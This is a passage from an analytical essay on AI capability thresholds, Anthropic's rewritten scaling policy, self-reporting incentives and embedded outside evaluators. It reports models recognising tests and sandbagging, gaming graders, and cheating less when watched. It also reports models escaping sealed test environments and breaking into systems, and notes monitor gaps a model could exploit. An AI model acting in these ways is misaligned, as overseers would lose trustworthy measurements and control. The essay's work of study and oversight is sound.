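The choice of baseline matters as much as the error band. Brinsa reports that METR subjectively attributed roughly 80% of the October increase to AI. If the pace was twice the old rate, that estimate implies it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The pace was then only about 1.7 times this no-AI baseline, and would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate to double it. Since the policy requires the pace to double relative to both baselines, this calculation suggests that Anthropic had not yet met the condition on observed progress. However, METR's estimate is too rough to settle the matter, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz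 quotes, concluded from the assessment and the policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

METR's historical period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the later increase. But the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-time jump. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

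### Using a forecast instead of a reading

The policy included the words "or expect", so Anthropic could act on a forecast. The announcement on 10 November came 118 days after the 15 July cut-off, and Anthropic finished training two more models in between. At twice the baseline pace, 118 days is nearly eight months of normal progress. If a company can forecast its progress further ahead than the total delay, $L + w + D$, it can have safeguards in place before the pace doubles.

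Like the adaptive traffic lights for earthquakes, such a rule works only as well as its forecasts. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its record is mixed, since it admits that it recognized past accelerations only afterwards. That gives it good reason to set its threshold to trigger early, but it also means its forecasts deserve more scrutiny.

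Anthropic also has some control over the progress it forecasts. Suppose it expects to make two years of normal progress in the next year, and then stops all progress for six weeks. The total falls to about 1.8 years, below the threshold. People looking back might call the forecast a false alarm, even though the pause kept it from coming true. Bank supervisors face the same problem when a bank survives after they intervene.

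### What the policy required and what Anthropic chose

For this threshold, the policy lists several plans:

- ambitious security research to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats
- systematic checks for harmful tendencies in the models
- an internal team that is better at finding ways around the safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them
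- risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic had launched some of the security projects by April, which shortened the response delay. The roadmap goals among these plans are not binding.

At a minimum, the policy requires a full outside review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has found to cross the threshold. Read literally, it does not yet require a review if Anthropic finds the threshold met only because it expects future models to cross it. However, METR had already reviewed the February and August reports, although neither covered a model that Anthropic had found to cross the threshold, and the trust that helps govern the company can request a review at any time. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

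When Anthropic meets the threshold, the policy requires it to delay training only if it is clearly in the lead, or if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Rivals were often only a few months behind, so the first condition probably did not hold. The policy also lets the company pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

Anthropic did choose to slow down in November. It put off its next major training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research. Neither measure appears in the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants Congress to pass. His proposals include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar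 to employees'.

Meeting the threshold may have influenced these decisions, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September, two months before the announcement. Since then, public concern and the approaching share sale had also given the company reasons to show caution.

The six-week delay postpones one training run while other research continues, so it will reduce the year's progress by less than a six-week halt to all research would. The 14-day wait applies to every new model. If a new one arrives every six weeks, the wait keeps it out of capability research for a third of the time before its successor arrives. Researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the benefit of the improvement. The wait gives evaluators two weeks to find problems before the new model starts helping to build the next one. Whether that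 is enough depends on how quickly their tests can reveal a dangerous ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Can anyone check the forecast?

METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included forecasts of how future models would perform, the kind of evidence behind the November announcement. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than even METR thinks ideal. Readers have less basis for judging the announcement itself, because METR published its findings five days earlier and did not review the announcement.

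Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

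His argument is strong for research methods but weaker for the forecast itself. Anthropic could publish the pace it expects and when it expects to reach it, without explaining how. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with later results, although competitors might learn something about the company's plans from even a single number. The theory of secret stress tests offers Anthropic little support, because it concerns a regulator hiding its model from a bank, whereas Anthropic is an operator hiding the evidence from the public.

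Outside evaluators with enough access could examine the full forecast confidentially. They could check its assumptions immediately but would have to wait until the models existed to check its accuracy. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

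## How do AI developers and models respond to thresholds they know?

Anthropic wrote the research threshold it met in November 2026, measured its own progress towards it, and would bear much of the burden of whatever it required. A bank, by contrast, can distort its accounts but can't rewrite its capital threshold. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, whereas a fault slips the same way whether or not a seismometer is recording.

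### Choices that can move a result

A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold without falsifying a score could skip a test, make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, postpone the test or reword the threshold. Anthropic has made choices of all four kinds. The evidence comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an update page on which Anthropic admits several lapses, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

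| Choice | What Anthropic did | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from its policy in February 2026 without explanation | Drop an area because a model is about to cross the threshold there |
| How hard to try | Ran some tests in 2024 without basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps | Test weakly on purpose |
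| When to test | Finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, then extended the interval from three months to six | Postpone a test until after a release |
| How to word the threshold | Reworded its research threshold in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May | Reword a threshold to exclude a model that has reached it |

The middle column doesn't prove any of the motives in the last column. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced its staff to rush and the lapses posed minimal risk. It had never made cyber operations a formal category, and Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to see a catastrophe in the dropped areas as unlikely. Mowshowitz instead suspects its models would have passed every cyber test. Anthropic also looks worse here than some developers because it keeps a public log of its changes and they don't.

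In 2024 Anthropic also stopped specifying the size of the buffer between a tested model and the threshold, which is required to use the margin formula, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a figure. Its first policy had called for a sixfold buffer and for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. That left a factor of 1.5 for building safeguards, or a little over two months at ninefold growth a year.

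Developers could also be tempted to train models with slightly less computation than a legal threshold, such as the European Union's, much as Chinese cities reported an index of 99. It is not known whether any developer does this, and the usual test for bunching is unlikely to settle the question. Suppose 20 models lie close to the threshold and would split evenly around it if nobody avoided it. If three developers each kept one model below it, the split would be 13 to 7, but chance alone would put 13 or more models below the threshold 13% of the time. Exact computation figures are also hard to get. Anthropic, for example, treats its computing power as a trade secret, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

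### The February 2026 rewrite

Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to putting stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given capability level, and to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but removed the language that implied a pause. Protection against theft by hostile states, which the old policy had required at higher capability levels, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

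Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default safeguards also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In return, it introduced its risk reports and safety roadmap.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company had strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but because it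 was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking governments and rivals to do the same.

The second reason was that a company acting alone can do only so much. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company that had promised such security would have to stop, possibly for years, while its rivals continued.

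Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a third reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but an insider also has little to gain from admitting that there was pressure on the company's risk assessments.

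The pressure follows from letting the operator judge itself. Let $K$ be the cost to a developer of declaring a crossing, $q$ the chance that outsiders discover an undeclared one, and $R$ the cost of being found out. A purely self-interested developer declares the crossing only if

$$K < qR.$$

If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold costs a developer $10 billion, and being caught not declaring it costs $20 billion, the developer declares only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. If the policy asks for less, so that declaring costs $2 billion, the developer declares if the chance is above 10%. Similarly, a larger speeding fine deters more drivers when the police decide who was speeding, but when drivers report their own speed, it also gives them more reason to report a lower one.

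Making a threshold less burdensome to cross should therefore produce more honest reports, but it also means less happens after a crossing. Anthropic's later conduct fits this, since it declared its research threshold met nine months after the rewrite, but one case can't show what it would have done under the old policy.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He agrees with TIME that Anthropic dropped its flagship safety pledge. He also objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but it would judge its own argument.

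In Anthropic's defence, its commitment to pause was always conditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people took the commitment as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

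The timing also raises suspicion. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower research threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On 10 February Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, in an assessment it called more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed, so it kept part of the protection.

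Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They would have liked Anthropic to make more firm commitments that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before the release of highly capable models.

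A self-imposed rule provides little of the commitment that Kydland and Prescott wanted from rules. Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever the company found it too burdensome, so the main penalty for changing it was damage to the company's reputation.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. In the policy report *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien finds that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. A model might underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*, or act more safely than it otherwise would. Sandbagging is the more direct problem for capability thresholds because it lowers the score that should trigger them.

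Most published measurements concern behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and couldn't rule out that its low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness, according to Fortune (2025). In Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model remarked on being in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 did. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary with the same title as O'Brien's report, adds that Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in their wording.

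What a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognised, so researchers can also look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. Digital Applied (2026) reports such a measurement from Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In coding exercises with a high risk of cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model exploited it. The awareness almost never appeared in the model's written reasoning. It affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

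That figure can't be applied to capability tests because it comes from training exercises that were chosen for their high risk and that reward high scores. On a capability test, a model trying to avoid restrictions would benefit from scoring low.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means. The model often cheated on impossible coding tasks, but it cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating. Before this training, presenting the task that way made little difference. Because Anthropic trained the model to misbehave, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

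In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says models might underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's reasons are that a person could instruct a model to do badly, or the model could do so by itself to improve its chances of deployment or reduce its monitoring. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

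The company concluded that awareness only partly undermines its assessments of whether models are aligned. Mowshowitz objects that awareness would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. Low rates of gaming among well-behaved models are weak evidence of how a dangerously misaligned model, the kind it is most important to catch, would behave.

### An error that grows with the hazard

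When a model recognises a test and underperforms, its score is biased downward, and repeating the test makes the wrong score look more certain without correcting the bias.

The concealment formula for cities and banks assumed that an operator hides a constant fraction $u$ of the hazard. A more capable model may be better both at recognising tests and at underperforming convincingly, so $u$ could rise with its true ability $x$. The score is then

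$$y = \bigl(1 - u(x)\bigr)\,x,$$

and it keeps rising with ability only while

$$u(x) + x\,u'(x) < 1.$$

In this invented example, the hidden share is $x/200$:

| True ability | Share hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18 |
| 60 | 30% | 42 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 140 | 70% | 42 |

The score peaks at 50 and then falls as the model becomes more dangerous. It reaches a threshold of 42 when true ability is 60, which is late but perhaps still useful, and it never reaches a threshold of 55. A tester who sees a score of 42 can't tell whether the model's ability is 60 or 140.

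Nobody knows how $u$ behaves in real models, and it may be close to zero. But if it grows, low thresholds are more reliable than high ones, because they trigger while models are still bad at hiding what they can do. This is an argument for the lower research threshold that Anthropic removed.

### Tests the model has not seen

Fresh questions prevent a model from repeating answers from its training data. Developers also have to keep them secret from the model, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database while looking for the answers to a test. Since 2024 Anthropic has not named its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests change too often. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass a specific test, but the staff who choose the tests still know what they contain.

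Someone outside the developer has to write the test questions to keep them from the developer. But outsiders who test a public model run into its safeguards. Vals AI, which tests models, reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 to the public. Outside testers therefore need the developer's cooperation to measure the abilities that matter most for a threshold.

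Even a new question can look like a test. To make its tests of behaviour harder to recognise, Anthropic now builds some of them from records of real work inside the company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists another method, which is to suppress the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. If a model behaves worse with that activity suppressed, its normal results were too favourable. Neither method fully solves the problem. In a separate study, Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main cases from runs in which the model never mentioned being in an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough.

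### Evidence from real use

A model doing ordinary tasks has less reason to suspect a test, so Anthropic also monitors what its models do inside the company. For the most common coding tools, one automated monitor covers a quarter of the sessions in which the model might take an action with serious effects. A second stage removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

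According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold but also discards most of the real alarms for two of the monitored problems. He worries less about random misses than about predictable ones, which a model could learn to exploit. Anthropic concedes that a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some gaps in the monitoring.

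Monitoring can also fail at simpler tasks. Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's incidents. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures.

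Evidence from real use is a lagging indicator because it arrives after people have started to rely on the model. It also shows only what the model did, so abilities that nobody has called on don't appear in it.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that when outsiders use a developer's private information to assess it, the developer can usually influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same for OpenAI. Six large American technology companies then signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

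Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff. They can't see customer data or privileged legal correspondence, and usually can't see the models' architecture. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive.

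OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether training encouraged models to secretly work against the company and whether its monitoring would detect this. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

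These arrangements also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

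Financial ties can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should be its embedded evaluator.

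Embedding evaluators with a developer should shorten the measurement lag, since they can examine a model during training instead of months later. It also makes it harder for the developer to run weak tests or choose a convenient test date unnoticed. It helps less with models that recognise tests, although access to training data and internal activity gives evaluators more ways to look for the problem. The teams are also small, and Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

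Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Before the failures of 2008, those examiners often knew of the danger and still acted late, even though they can order a bank to change course. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to act.
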